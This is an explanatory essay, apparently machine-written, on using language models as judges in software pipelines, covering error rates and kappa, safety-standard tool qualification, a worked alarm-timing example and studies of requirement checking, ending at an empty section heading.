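# Language models as judges in software engineering: reliability, safety and the evaluation they need

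## What it means to let a language model judge in a software pipeline

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. Software teams first used these models to write code. They now also use them to decide whether a requirement is clear enough to build from, whether a design meets it, whether a product complies with a regulation, and whether a code change should be accepted. Researchers call this use "LLM-as-a-judge". Much of its appeal is that it saves time and money. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge. Models also produce far more code than the available experts can read.

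### Where a project makes decisions

A software pipeline is the series of steps that takes a change from an idea to a running product. A guide to secure pipelines, published in March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), divides the work into seven phases: plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy and operate. Engineers call the automated part a CI/CD pipeline, for continuous integration and continuous deployment, and an earlier NIST document lists its typical stages as build, test, package and deploy. To move from one phase to the next, a change must pass what NIST calls control gates, which are technical or organisational checks that let work proceed, stop it, or send information back to the people responsible.

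Many of these checks are old and mechanical. A compiler rejects a program with a syntax error, and a test suite stops a build when a test fails. Other checks have always needed a reader because their criteria are written in ordinary language.

That sentence is often a requirement. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, as reproduced by NIST, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. The constraints make the requirement checkable. For example, adding "within 2 seconds of losing the signal" to "The monitor shall raise an alarm" gives a reviewer a time limit to check.

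A compliance obligation usually comes from outside the project. The ISO definition quoted in Nimonik's *Compliance Obligations Overview* covers both laws an organisation must follow and commitments it chooses to take on, such as contracts and industry standards. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a mandatory example. Its first annex, reprinted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), requires makers of products with digital elements to put them on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" where that clause applies. Whoever checks a product against those words must first decide to whom a vulnerability must be known, on what date, and under which configuration it must be exploitable.

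Between the first requirement and release, a project depends on many judgements. Somebody decides whether each requirement is unambiguous and verifiable, whether the design satisfies it, whether the code follows the design and whether the tests would fail if it did not. Makers of dangerous products add a hazard analysis, which works through the ways the product could hurt someone, and a safety argument, which sets out why it is acceptably safe. Both need checking too. *Advancing Software Quality* (Patil, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers from 2023 to early 2025 and describes uses of language models at most of these stages, including requirements analysis, code review, test generation and compliance checks. NIST is more cautious in its own demonstration project, where models propose work items, code and fixes, and accountable people approve every output. In the project's guide, NIST says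 that automated controls should support manual release authorisation without replacing it.

### Inside a judging component

A language model only returns text, so a pipeline needs other software to assemble the model's input and act on its output. *Large Language Models as Software Components*, a 2024 taxonomy of LLM-based applications, calls a single integration of a model into a larger system an "LLM component."

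A judging component consists of a language model, its prompt and the surrounding code, and it outputs a verdict on an engineering artefact. This definition is in the spirit of *Large Language Models as Software Components* (2024). An artefact is anything a project produces and may have to check, such as a requirement, design, program, test or hazard analysis.

He and colleagues define the judging step as a function with four inputs and up to three outputs. The first input is the type of evaluation, which may be grading a single item, comparing two, or ranking several. The others are the criteria, such as correctness or readability; the item or items to judge; and, optionally, a reference, such as a program already known to solve the task. The function returns a result, which may be a score, a category such as yes or no, a ranking, or the choice of the best candidate. It may also return an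 explanation of the result and feedback on how to improve the item. An earlier version by He and colleagues explicitly excludes tools that only measure how closely an artefact resembles a reference text, because such tools need the reference and cannot give reasons.

Most pipeline checks grade a single item, such as a design, so the team knows whether it is good enough. A model that reliably picks the better of two designs may still be of little help, since both can fail the requirement.

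When an engineer saves a new version of a design document, a script gathers the design, the requirement and perhaps some related files, and inserts them into a prompt that states the criteria and the answer format. The model generates a reply. Code then searches the reply for the specified field, reads "compliant" or "non-compliant" from it, and posts a comment, closes a ticket or blocks the change.

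Mistakes can enter at each of these steps, and not all of them are the model's. If the script leaves out the file that holds a critical setting, no model can find the error in it. The programmer must also decide beforehand whether a reply with no readable verdict counts as a pass. Access to tools affects accuracy too. He and colleagues report an experiment by Findeis and others in which a judge's agreement with the correct answers on Python programs rose from below 42% to about 72% once it could run code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, describes the method as promising but fragile, because verdicts shift with the model, task format and prompt wording. A measured error rate therefore applies to the whole component, and may no longer hold if the prompt changes.

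### A design that reads well and fails

Suppose a patient monitor is required to raise an alarm within 2 seconds of losing the sensor's signal. Under the design, the monitor polls the sensor (asks it for a reply) every 1.5 seconds and raises the alarm after two consecutive missed polls.

The design fails its requirement because the alarm can sound as late as 3 seconds after the sensor fails. Suppose the sensor answers a poll at time zero and fails immediately afterwards. It misses the polls at 1.5 and 3.0 seconds, and the alarm sounds only after the second miss. Without a timeline, the design seems plausible because the polling interval is shorter than the limit, and waiting for a second miss is a sensible guard against alarms over one dropped message.

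It fails only some of the time, because the delay depends on when the signal disappears. If that happens just before a poll, the alarm follows after about 1.5 seconds. If the signal disappears at a random moment, the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.5 and 3 seconds, so about one loss in three produces an alarm in time. An engineer who tests the device by pulling the cable once therefore has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it pass. The worst delay is the number of misses times the polling interval, so a two-miss rule needs an interval of at most 1 second, or slightly less to allow for processing time.

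Under the definition, this task grades a single item on worst-case timing, without a reference. The correct result is "non-compliant", with the timeline as explanation and a shorter interval as feedback. An easy mistake would be to return "compliant" and explain, fluently and with correct arithmetic, that 1.5 is less than 2. A capable model that sees only these two sentences may well work out the timeline. But in a real project, the interval might be in a configuration file and the two-miss rule forty pages into a design document, with nothing to show that they are related.

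### Advice, filter and gate

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the surrounding code uses it. In an advisory role, the verdict informs a person who looks at the artefact anyway. If the component wrongly marks the alarm design as compliant, the reviewing engineer can still draw the timeline and overrule it. The error does harm to the extent that the engineer relies on the verdict and skips the check. If the component wrongly marks the design as non-compliant, the engineer spends a few minutes reading the objection and dismissing it.

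When the component acts as a filter, its verdict decides what a person sees. Suppose engineers review only the designs it rejects. They never see the alarm design, which it accepted, so they have no chance to disagree with the verdict. They also spend time reviewing sound designs that it wrongly rejected, and if there are many of these, they may stop expecting to find problems.

In a gate role, the model's verdict decides whether work proceeds. If the model wrongly approves the faulty design, the design goes on into code, and the team depends on a later check to catch it, perhaps the single cable test that passes one time in three. A wrong rejection now halts sound work until someone makes an unnecessary fix or overrides the gate. The technical step from adviser to gate can be very small. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets an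 administrator make the model's approval of a proposed change count towards merging it. Even when the code barely changes, the team needs a much stronger case for trusting the component. Some safety standards therefore require tool qualification, a documented demonstration that a team can rely on a development tool for a stated use.

### Counting the errors

Researchers need artefacts with known answers to score a judging component. The answer they treat as correct is called the reference label, and it usually comes from experts, tests or known defects. The false acceptance rate is the share of defective or non-compliant artefacts that the component passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound artefacts that it rejects.

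These names are longer than the usual "false positive" and "false negative", but those terms change meaning from paper to paper. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which tests whether models recognise code that conforms to its requirement, a false negative is a correct program that the model rejects. In vulnerability scanning, a false negative is a flaw that the scanner misses, which is the opposite mistake.

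Recall is the share of defective artefacts that the component rejects, and precision is the share of rejected artefacts that are defective.

Suppose a component with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 26% checks 1,000 artefacts, 50 of which are non-compliant. It rejects 45 of the non-compliant artefacts and accepts the other 5. It also rejects 247 of the 950 sound artefacts. Only 45 of its 292 rejections are correct, so its precision is about 15% although its recall is 90%. An engineer reviewing the rejected artefacts would find nothing wrong with about 17 of every 20.

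This component might still be useful as a filter. Engineers would read 292 artefacts instead of 1,000, but 5 defects would go unreviewed. If it were used as a gate, it would block about a quarter of all sound work.

The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of artefacts that are defective. Sound artefacts outnumber defective ones by 19 to 1, so even a moderate false rejection rate produces more wrong rejections than right ones. If 500 of the 1,000 artefacts were defective and the two error rates stayed the same, the component would make 450 right rejections and 130 wrong ones, and precision would rise to 78%. A test set with equal numbers of defective and sound items can therefore make a component look far more precise than it will be on a project where defects are rare.

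Raw agreement with the labels is misleading in a different way. A program that always answers "compliant" agrees with the labels on 950 of the 1,000 artefacts but catches no defects. The component above agrees on only 748 but catches 45 defects.

Cohen's kappa is the common correction. It measures the agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, and *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, gives the formula as

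κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if both judges voted independently, each at its own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the program that always answers "compliant", the expected agreement is 95% as well, so the numerator is zero and so is kappa. For the component, the expected agreement is 0.292 × 0.05 + 0.708 × 0.95, or about 0.687, and kappa comes to 0.19.

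| Judge and base rate (1,000 artefacts) | Defects that escape | Sound artefacts rejected | Precision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, 50 defective | 5 | 247 | 15% | 74.8% | 0.19 |
| Always "compliant", 50 defective | 50 | 0 | no rejections | 95% | 0 |
| Component, 500 defective | 50 | 130 | 78% | 82% | 0.64 |

Kappa exposes the empty judge, but it also depends on the share of defects in the data. The component's kappa more than triples between the first and last rows, although its two error rates are the same in both. *AdversaBench*, which traces this effect to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti, explains that when one label dominates, chance agreement rises and kappa falls sharply, even between judges who agree on the hard cases. A kappa measured on one data set is therefore a poor guide to the kappa on another with a different share of defects.

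Reported agreement still needs to be corrected for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, and found raw agreement 34 to 41 points above kappa, the corrected measure, for all of them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the labels 85% of the time with a kappa of 0.51. Part of that gap is built into the formula, since any imperfect judge has a kappa below its raw agreement, and results on chat answers may not hold for engineering artefacts. Even so, a vendor's figure of 85% agreement doesn't show how much better than chance the judge performs.

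*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that kappa is the wrong measure where the truth is known, because it measures consistency between two labellers, not correctness. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the defective items that a judge labels correctly and the sound items that it labels correctly. The component scores 82% at either base rate, and the program that always answers "compliant" scores 50%. This is an improvement, but the average gives a percentage point of false acceptance the same weight as a point of false rejection, and a safety engineer would rarely weigh them equally. Reporting both error rates with the base rate lets each team apply its own weights.

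### What researchers have tested so far

In August 2025, a literature search by He and colleagues found 42 studies of model judges in software engineering: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. The March 2025 version of their review had covered 16. Most of the 42 studies concern code, with 27 examining models that judge generated code and eight examining models that judge summaries of code.

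Only four of the studies concern requirements, and they examine rather different tasks. Lubos and colleagues had Llama 2 check requirements against nine quality characteristics from ISO 29148, such as whether each is unambiguous and verifiable. Quattrocchi and colleagues had ten models grade user stories, which are short descriptions of a feature from the user's point of view. Ahmed and colleagues asked whether a sentence in a requirements document expresses a cause and its effect. Reinpold and colleagues came closest to the alarm example by asking models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a system specification fulfils its requirements. All the models named here are at least two years old. The review's classification of artefacts has no category for regulations, hazard analyses or safety arguments.

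The samples are also small. He and colleagues cite studies of 450, 420 and 363 items, and two that reached opposite conclusions on whether model judges assess code summaries better than older text-similarity measures. They also object to the common practice of merging several experts' ratings into a single "gold label". Competent engineers can differ over whether code is readable or a design maintainable, so the merged label counts a defensible minority view as an error. The alarm design avoids this problem because its timeline has one right answer, but the Cyber Resilience Act also demands "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", which has no single right answer.

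Some of the wider literature is also hard to reuse. In Patil's survey, nearly 19% of the papers did not state which model they had used, and nearly 30% named no data set or used none, so a team could not tell how to repeat those tests on a current model.

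## What safety standards demand of a tool that judges

A judging component can make a product more dangerous, even though it never edits the design it reads, if the team drops other checks because of it. Suppose 50 designs are defective and human reviewers catch 40 of them. The team then adds a component with a false acceptance rate of 30%. If the engineers still review every design, and the component's misses are unrelated to theirs, it catches seven of the remaining ten and three escape. If the component replaces the reviewers, 15 escape.

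The component is equally good in both cases, so safety standards classify a tool by how a project uses it. They count both the errors a tool introduces and the errors it misses as possible harms. Committees wrote the three standards discussed here between 2010 and 2018, before software teams could use language models as judges, so applying them to a judging component requires reading their definitions closely.

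### Three ways to classify a tool

Car makers work to ISO 26262. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. They use these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development work must be.

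Part 8 of the standard covers the tools. Engineers first decide whether an error in the tool could affect safety. According to *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, in the glossary of the software vendor itemis, this "tool impact" includes preventing the discovery of an error already in the product. Engineers then estimate how likely the project is to catch the tool's mistake elsewhere. Validas, which sells tool qualification, lists the grades as high, medium, and low or unknown. For a tool with a possible impact, high detection leads to tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), medium to TCL2 and low to TCL3.

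The names are confusing because TCL3 is the level at which the project has the least protection against the tool's errors. Siemens explains that TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification, and that the suitability of each qualification method depends on the ASIL. It also objects to vendors who claim that a tool has "achieved" a level. A vendor cannot know what other checks a customer will run. At TCL1 a team need not qualify the tool, but Validas warns that the team must then verify the tool's output instead of relying on it.

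Aircraft makers use DO-178C, the guidance on airborne software, and its companion document on tools, DO-330. They assign software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, with A the most critical. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind both documents as explicit arguments. The argument for tools starts from the principle that a tool must provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates.

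DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria. Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator. Criterion 2 applies to a tool that automates a verification step if the team also uses its output to justify cutting another verification or development step. Criterion 3 applies to a tool that can at worst miss an error, if the team doesn't use its output to justify such a cut.

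The criterion and the software level together determine which of five tool qualification levels applies, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the correspondence in its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Criterion 1 leads to TQL-1 for Level A software and TQL-4 for Level D. Criterion 2 leads to TQL-4 for Levels A and B and TQL-5 for Levels C and D. Criterion 3 leads to TQL-5 at every software level. TQL-1 requires much more work than TQL-5, with 76 objectives compared with 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE.

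The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) gives the example of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Criterion 2 applies if a team uses the analyser's results to justify dropping certain tests, while criterion 3 applies if the team claims credit only for the analysis itself. Credit means the authority's acceptance that the tool's use has met an objective.

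IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a simpler scheme. Its software part, IEC's *EN 61508-3:2010* (2010), covers the tools used to develop a system as well as the system's own software. In training slides, the testing company UL (2024) describes class T1 as tools whose outputs cannot contribute to the executable code, such as text editors and design support tools. Class T2 tools support the test or verification of a design or program, and an error in one can leave a defect undetected but cannot create one. Class T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the executable code.

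### The alarm design under each scheme

A real patient monitor would come under medical-device rules, so this example has the same polling logic applied to a sensor in a car, an aircraft or a factory machine. The limit is still 2 seconds, and the design still polls every 1.5 seconds and waits for two misses. A judging component reads the requirement and the design and wrongly returns "compliant".

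In the first case, nobody checks the timing again. Under ISO 26262, the component has an impact because it let an existing error through, and later checks are unlikely to catch its mistake. It is therefore classified as TCL3, and the team must qualify it.

The team could add a timing test that engineers run regardless of the component's verdict. Whether this counts as high detection depends on the test. Pulling the cable once at a random moment catches the fault only two times in three. Five pulls at independent random moments would all miss the fault with probability (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%, so together they catch it more than 99% of the time. A test that cuts the signal just after a successful poll catches it on the first attempt. With either of these stronger tests, the team could argue for TCL1 and skip qualification. The argument fails if engineers skip the test for designs the component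 has passed, or if they base the test plan on the component's explanation that 1.5 is less than 2.

Under the aviation scheme, by contrast, a component that replaces only the design review falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5, even for Level A software. If the team also cites the verdict as a reason to drop the timing test, criterion 2 applies and the component needs TQL-4 for Level A or B software. Keeping the test therefore lowers the required level but does not clearly remove the need to qualify the component. The Forum for Aeronautical Software waives qualification of a checking tool when someone independently verifies its output, provided that the verification includes confirming the activity the tool automates. A timing test does not repeat a design review, but the wording leaves room for an applicant to argue that the test is confirmation enough for a component that judges only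 worst-case timing.

The test is worth keeping in any case, because DO-178C, as Pothon quotes it, gives worst-case execution time as an example of a property that reviews and analyses alone may not establish.

Under IEC 61508 the component is a T2 tool with or without the test, because the class depends on what an error in the tool can do, regardless of later checks. A supplier might try to classify the component as T1 by calling it a design support tool. That description fits a model that suggests clearer wording for a design, but a model that judges whether the design meets its requirement is doing verification.

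| Scheme | Component with no later timing check | Component with an independent timing test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL3, qualification needed | TCL1 if the test reliably exposes the fault, no qualification |
| DO-178C, Level A or B | TQL-4 if the verdict also justifies dropping the test | TQL-5 for the design review it replaces |
| IEC 61508-3 | T2 | T2 |

### What qualification rests on

Many judging components use a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's servers and which nobody outside the vendor can inspect. This does not prevent qualification at TQL-5, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software calls "a full black box approach" and which needs no evidence of how the tool was developed. According to Holloway and Graydon, the team must show that it has defined what the tool is for, installed it correctly, verified that its outputs comply with its requirements, controlled its versions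 and examined its known problems.

The tool's requirements come first, and for a checker they state which errors it must detect. "Reject any design in which the number of misses multiplied by the polling interval exceeds the limit" is a requirement that a team could write and test. "Reject any design that does not meet its requirement" is much harder, because it covers every kind of requirement and every way of describing a design. Pothon describes the same difficulty with conventional checkers of generated code. Tests should show that the checker finds the errors for every permitted element of the input, in every permitted combination, and the number of tests can become very large. The input to those checkers is a modelling language with a finite list of elements. A design document in English has no such list, so the team would have to restrict the input, perhaps to a fixed template with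 fields for interval, misses and limit, which an ordinary script could check.

Version control is a more practical problem. At TQL-5 the team must identify versions unambiguously and use only authorised releases of the tool. It can do this for its own prompt and code. But the vendor of a hosted model decides when to change the serving software and when to retire a version, so the system may change while the model name in the team's configuration file stays the same. A dated model name helps to the extent that the vendor commits to keeping everything behind it fixed.

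Repeatability is harder to establish. In *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*, Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues (2021) argue that determinism is a prerequisite for qualifiable software. For the tools they discuss, which transform engineering models, this means that the transformation finishes in finite time and produces the same output for the same input. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a weighted list, so it can give two different verdicts on the same design. Always choosing the most likely piece removes most of this variation, though a shared server can still introduce small numerical differences.

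Even if a language model is deterministic, test results support a weaker conclusion about it than the same results would about a conventional tool. A tester who tries an ordinary timing checker on a dozen designs can also read its formula and see why it will handle a thirteenth. A deterministic model will repeat its verdicts on the same dozen designs, but she still has little reason to expect a correct verdict on a design that phrases the two-miss rule differently. How many more tests could make up for this is a statistical question that the definitions above do not settle.

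Finally, the team must examine the tool's known problems and decide whether they undermine its requirements. The maker of a static analyser can publish a list of constructs that the tool handles wrongly, and a project can ban those constructs or review them by hand. The known weaknesses of language models are usually tendencies, such as sensitivity to prompt wording. A project cannot ban the designs that trigger such a weakness if nobody can recognise them beforehand.

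TQL-4 is harder to meet. Holloway and Graydon list the additional evidence it requires, which must show that the tool's detailed requirements refine its operational ones, that its algorithms are accurate, that the program satisfies those requirements and that the tests cover them. Much of this has to come from the tool's developer, and Pothon notes that a team may struggle to obtain such data even for ordinary commercial tools. It is unclear what a detailed requirement for a language model's trained weights would look like. A team that wants to use a model's verdicts to cut other checks on Level A or B software therefore faces a much harder task than one that uses the same component to replace a single review.

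### When the model changes

These demands arguably rule out most use of hosted models as qualified tools, because qualification applies to one version of a tool. Vendors replace their models within months, while an aircraft programme lasts for years. The team would have to repeat the qualification for every release, and the vendor might already be retiring the version by the time the team finished.

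Tietz and colleagues note that qualification is bound to a specific application and that the tool's user bears full responsibility for it, so a vendor's certificate cannot settle whether a new version is qualified. However, a change does not automatically void all the earlier qualification work. For verification tools qualified under the older DO-178B, the FAA advises analysing the change's impact, then either reverifying the tool under the old process or requalifying it under DO-330. The same applies when the tool's operating environment changes. An impact analysis can limit the new work to what the change affected. For example, if a new release of a static analyser alters only its report layout, engineers can compare the source code and need not repeat the analysis tests.

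For a judging component, this helps with the surrounding code. A script that posts verdicts as comments can change without affecting the verdicts, and an engineer can show that by reading it. New model weights, however, can alter every verdict at once, and an engineer cannot identify which ones by comparing the old and new weights. A reworded prompt has much the same effect. After either change, the team cannot use the impact analysis to safely exclude any tests, so it must rerun them all. In practice, the argument about new versions is therefore right for the model and the prompt, even though the rule as written is milder.

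The amount of work this takes is less clear. A team that already has labelled test designs can run a new model over them automatically, perhaps overnight, and the labels remain valid. People still have to examine the new failures, update the evidence and satisfy an independent reviewer. Using a second model to grade the explanations would raise the same problem at TQL-1 to TQL-4, because the Forum for Aeronautical Software states that tools used to develop or verify a tool at those levels need qualification themselves unless someone verifies their output.

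### Four ways to avoid qualifying the model

The first way is to verify each output, as aviation projects routinely do with compilers. According to the Forum, a source code compiler usually needs no qualification because the project tests the resulting program anyway.

An engineer can check a compiler's output by running the program, which is a different and often easier task than compiling it. Checking a judge's verdict of "compliant" means repeating the review that the judge was supposed to save, because she must read the requirement and the design and decide whether one meets the other. Rejections are easier to check. If the judge rejects a design because two polls take 3 seconds, she can confirm the timeline in a minute. If it accepts a corrected design because two polls at 0.9 seconds take 1.8, she can check the multiplication just as fast, but she must also make sure that no other rule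 in the document adds a delay. Full output verification therefore keeps the benefit of a second reader but loses most of the saved time. It also earns less credit. Pothon explains that a team that verifies the code from an unqualified generator is still not allowed to reduce its testing.

Using a second language model to verify the first is equivalent to a proposal that Pothon rejects for conventional tools. He argues that if one unqualified tool earns no credit, neither do two. He allows that a second tool may find more errors, and that projects have sometimes won acceptance for a pair of unqualified tools on simple jobs such as comparing two files. This is his own view, and the Forum could not reach a consensus on it. Even those who are more lenient would want the tools to be dissimilar, meaning that the project has taken steps to stop both from making the same error. Pothon would not count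 two tools as dissimilar if they share code libraries. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text, and that overlap is harder to remove than a shared library.

A team can also restrict the component to advice. Under the Forum's reading, a tool needs no qualification if the project does not use it to establish compliance with any objective. An engineer who reviews every design in full may therefore use a model to look for things she has missed. This is the simplest of the four options, and it keeps the gain in the opening example, where only three defects escape. The exemption no longer holds if her team starts reviewing only the designs the model flags, because the model is then a filter and the project has reduced a review process.

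Another option is to freeze an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained weights so that anyone can run a copy. The team keeps the weights, the serving software and the machine unchanged, which prevents silent updates and makes the output much more repeatable. This provides the stable conditions a qualification test needs, but it doesn't make the component more likely to pass. An English design document is still as hard to specify, and the model's tendencies still have to be turned into a list of known faults. The team also gives up any improvement in later models unless it repeats the tests.

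The most promising route gives the verdict to a different kind of tool. The language model translates the requirement and the design into a formula, and a conventional program, which the team can qualify, evaluates it. For the alarm the formula would be

m × p + d ≤ L

where m is the number of missed polls, p the polling interval, d the processing delay and L the limit. With m = 2, p = 1.5 and L = 2, the left side is at least 3 and the design fails, every time and for a reason that anyone can read.

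*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a workflow of this kind for vehicles. Language models extract structure from written requirements and generate preliminary behaviour models, organised as chains of events. Before any code reaches the target hardware, the workflow checks the behaviour models for inconsistencies, including broken causal chains and violations of end-to-end time budgets. A conventional time-budget check would catch the alarm's error, provided the chain contained both polls.

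That proviso is the weak point, because the model may write the wrong formula. If it writes p ≤ L, the qualified program will confirm that 1.5 is less than 2 and pass the faulty design every time. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports mixed success rates. One system, SpecGen, produced verifiable specifications for 279 of 384 programs, or 73%. In another experiment, the specifications that GPT-4o wrote for C programs often failed verification. The survey found better results for small statements about one point in a program than for complete specifications. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. These success rates also don't measure how often a specification matches the intended requirement, since a prover can verify one that doesn't.

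Even so, people have less to check. An engineer can read one line of mathematics and judge whether it captures the requirement. Once she has approved it, the checker can apply it to every later version of the design without a language model. The values for m and p must still come from the design, and if a language model extracts them, someone must verify them too. The method works for the timing of an alarm but helps little with a criterion such as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", which no one has reduced to a formula.

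### AI in the product and AI among the tools

Standards have begun to appear for artificial intelligence in safety-critical products, but they do not cover AI used as a development tool. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on arguing that AI-based systems within a vehicle are safe, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes it as tailoring and extending ISO 26262 for AI elements. ISO/PAS 8800 would apply to a neural network in a car that recognised when a sensor had failed. A language model that checks the polling design on an engineer's computer falls under ISO 26262, which already covers confidence in software tools. If a project uses both, evidence that the network recognises failures on the road does not show how often the language model overlooks a timing error.

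Some in the industry read the existing tool rules this way. LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises clients to treat an AI workflow as a tool under ISO 26262 and to work out its confidence level explicitly before assuming TCL1. Its recommendations range from recording where AI-assisted work came from to keeping AI out altogether until the team has qualified it at TCL3. Qt, a software vendor, is more conservative. Its code analyser Axivion uses no AI internally but passes its findings to AI tools, and Qt says this separation makes the analyser viable for work under ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and DO-330. Both companies have a commercial interest, but Qt's separation follows the same logic as the formula checker. *Culture Clashes* (April 2026), an engineering paper on uses of language models across the lifecycle of safety-critical systems, also cautions that the models remain prone to error and that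 their outputs may fall short of the quality such systems need.

The FAA's circular and its counterpart from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, both rest on DO-178C, and EASA has aligned its text with the FAA's as far as practicable. The three criteria concern what a tool's errors could do, whatever technology it uses, so they apply to a language model that replaces a design review as they do to any other checker. The FAA describes its circular as one acceptable means of showing compliance, not the only one. DO-330 also allows alternative methods of qualification, although Pothon stresses that these must still satisfy DO-330's objectives. An applicant could therefore propose to demonstrate a model's reliability statistically, but would have to persuade the authority that the evidence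 gives at least as much confidence as the review the model replaces.

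## Tests on labelled data: requirements and conformance of code

To demonstrate a model's reliability statistically, a team needs artefacts with reference labels. Researchers usually insert each labelled artefact into a fixed prompt and count how often the model's verdict differs from the label. Because the artefacts and labels stay the same, they can swap the model or reword the prompt and see how the errors change.

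Labelling the data takes the most effort. In *Challenges in applying large language models to requirements engineering tasks*, Norheim, Rebentisch and colleagues (2024) note that a commercial aircraft may have tens or even hundreds of thousands of requirements, and that adapting a model to a task takes examples labelled by an expert, preferably by several to reduce bias. They divide work on requirements into five tasks: generating requirements, translating them into another form, assessing their quality, analysing them for later engineering work, and proposing designs that satisfy them. Analysis had attracted the most research with language models, mostly on sorting requirements into types.

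The tests described here require a verdict on whether a requirement is good or whether a product meets it, which sorting doesn't provide. Their labels come from votes among engineers, formal rules, or programs with known bugs, and the source matters a good deal when interpreting the error rates.

### Is the requirement well written?

According to ISO 29148, a good requirement is appropriately detailed, complete, correct, feasible, necessary, singular (about one thing only), unambiguous and verifiable, and it conforms to a standard template. In *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, whether each of 73 requirements had each of these nine characteristics. Llama 2 had written ten of the requirements itself, for a stopwatch app. The other 63 came from DigitalHome, a real smart-home project.

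At least four people with a background in software engineering judged each requirement before they saw the model's verdict, and their majority vote became the label. Lubos and colleagues labelled the requirement as flawed if there was no majority or if most of the people were unsure.

By these labels, Llama 2 rejected far too many sound items. On the stopwatch app it caught 25 of the 28 flaws the engineers had found, but it also rejected 25 of the 62 items they had accepted, a false rejection rate of 40%. It did worse on DigitalHome, where the published precision of 13% and recall of 74% work out to 43 correct rejections and 299 wrong ones. It therefore rejected about 59% of the sound items and missed about a quarter of the flaws. Kappa was 0.40 on the stopwatch app and 0.05 on DigitalHome. Of the 63 DigitalHome requirements, the engineers considered 51 verifiable, while Llama 2 considered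 only two verifiable.

In at least one case, the model's answer is easier to defend than the engineers'. One requirement is that a stopwatch app must run "without significant lag or errors". Most of the engineers judged this verifiable, but Llama 2 did not. Under the ISO definition, someone must be able to prove that the product fulfils the requirement, ideally by measuring it, and this requirement sets no limit on lag to measure against. Some of the model's supposed errors may therefore be errors in the labels, though almost certainly not all 299.

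Lubos and colleagues then showed the engineers the model's verdicts and explanations. The engineers rated at least 70% of the explanations as plausible for every characteristic in both projects, and 100% for most. These ratings are weak evidence that the verdicts were right. For verifiability in DigitalHome, the model rejected 61 of 63 requirements, most of which the engineers had accepted, yet they found 70% of its explanations plausible. They also considered most of the model's rewritten requirements better than the originals.

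After seeing the model's verdicts, many engineers changed their minds. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.75 on the stopwatch app and from 0.05 to 0.22 on DigitalHome. Lubos and colleagues suggest that the model had given the engineers a new perspective, and the requirement about lag shows how that could happen. But the model's recall also rose to 100% on both projects, which means that the engineers dropped every flaw they had found that the model had missed, three on the stopwatch app and about 15 on DigitalHome. Engineers who deferred to the model would produce the same pattern. Without an independent set of labels, the study cannot show whether the model corrected the engineers' mistakes or just persuaded them to agree.

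*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) uses a narrower idea of verifiability. In its pipeline, language models extract single requirements from a text, decide which of them a given system model could confirm or refute, and translate those into queries for UPPAAL SMC, a program that checks timed models by simulating them many times. The paper reports that the language models reliably filtered out unverifiable requirements in three scenarios. Whether a system model contains the relevant variable is a much more definite question than whether a requirement is verifiable in general, so this is a different test from the one by Lubos and colleagues. Three scenarios are also few, and the paper lists tests with more language models, more repetitions and a wider range of systems as future work.

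The paper also found that scoring queries by comparing them character by character with the expected ones made the models seem much worse than they were, because differently written queries can mean the same thing. In the alarm design, for example, "m × p ≤ L" and "L ≥ m × p" are the same check, but a strict text comparison would count one of them as wrong.

### Does the specification meet its requirements?

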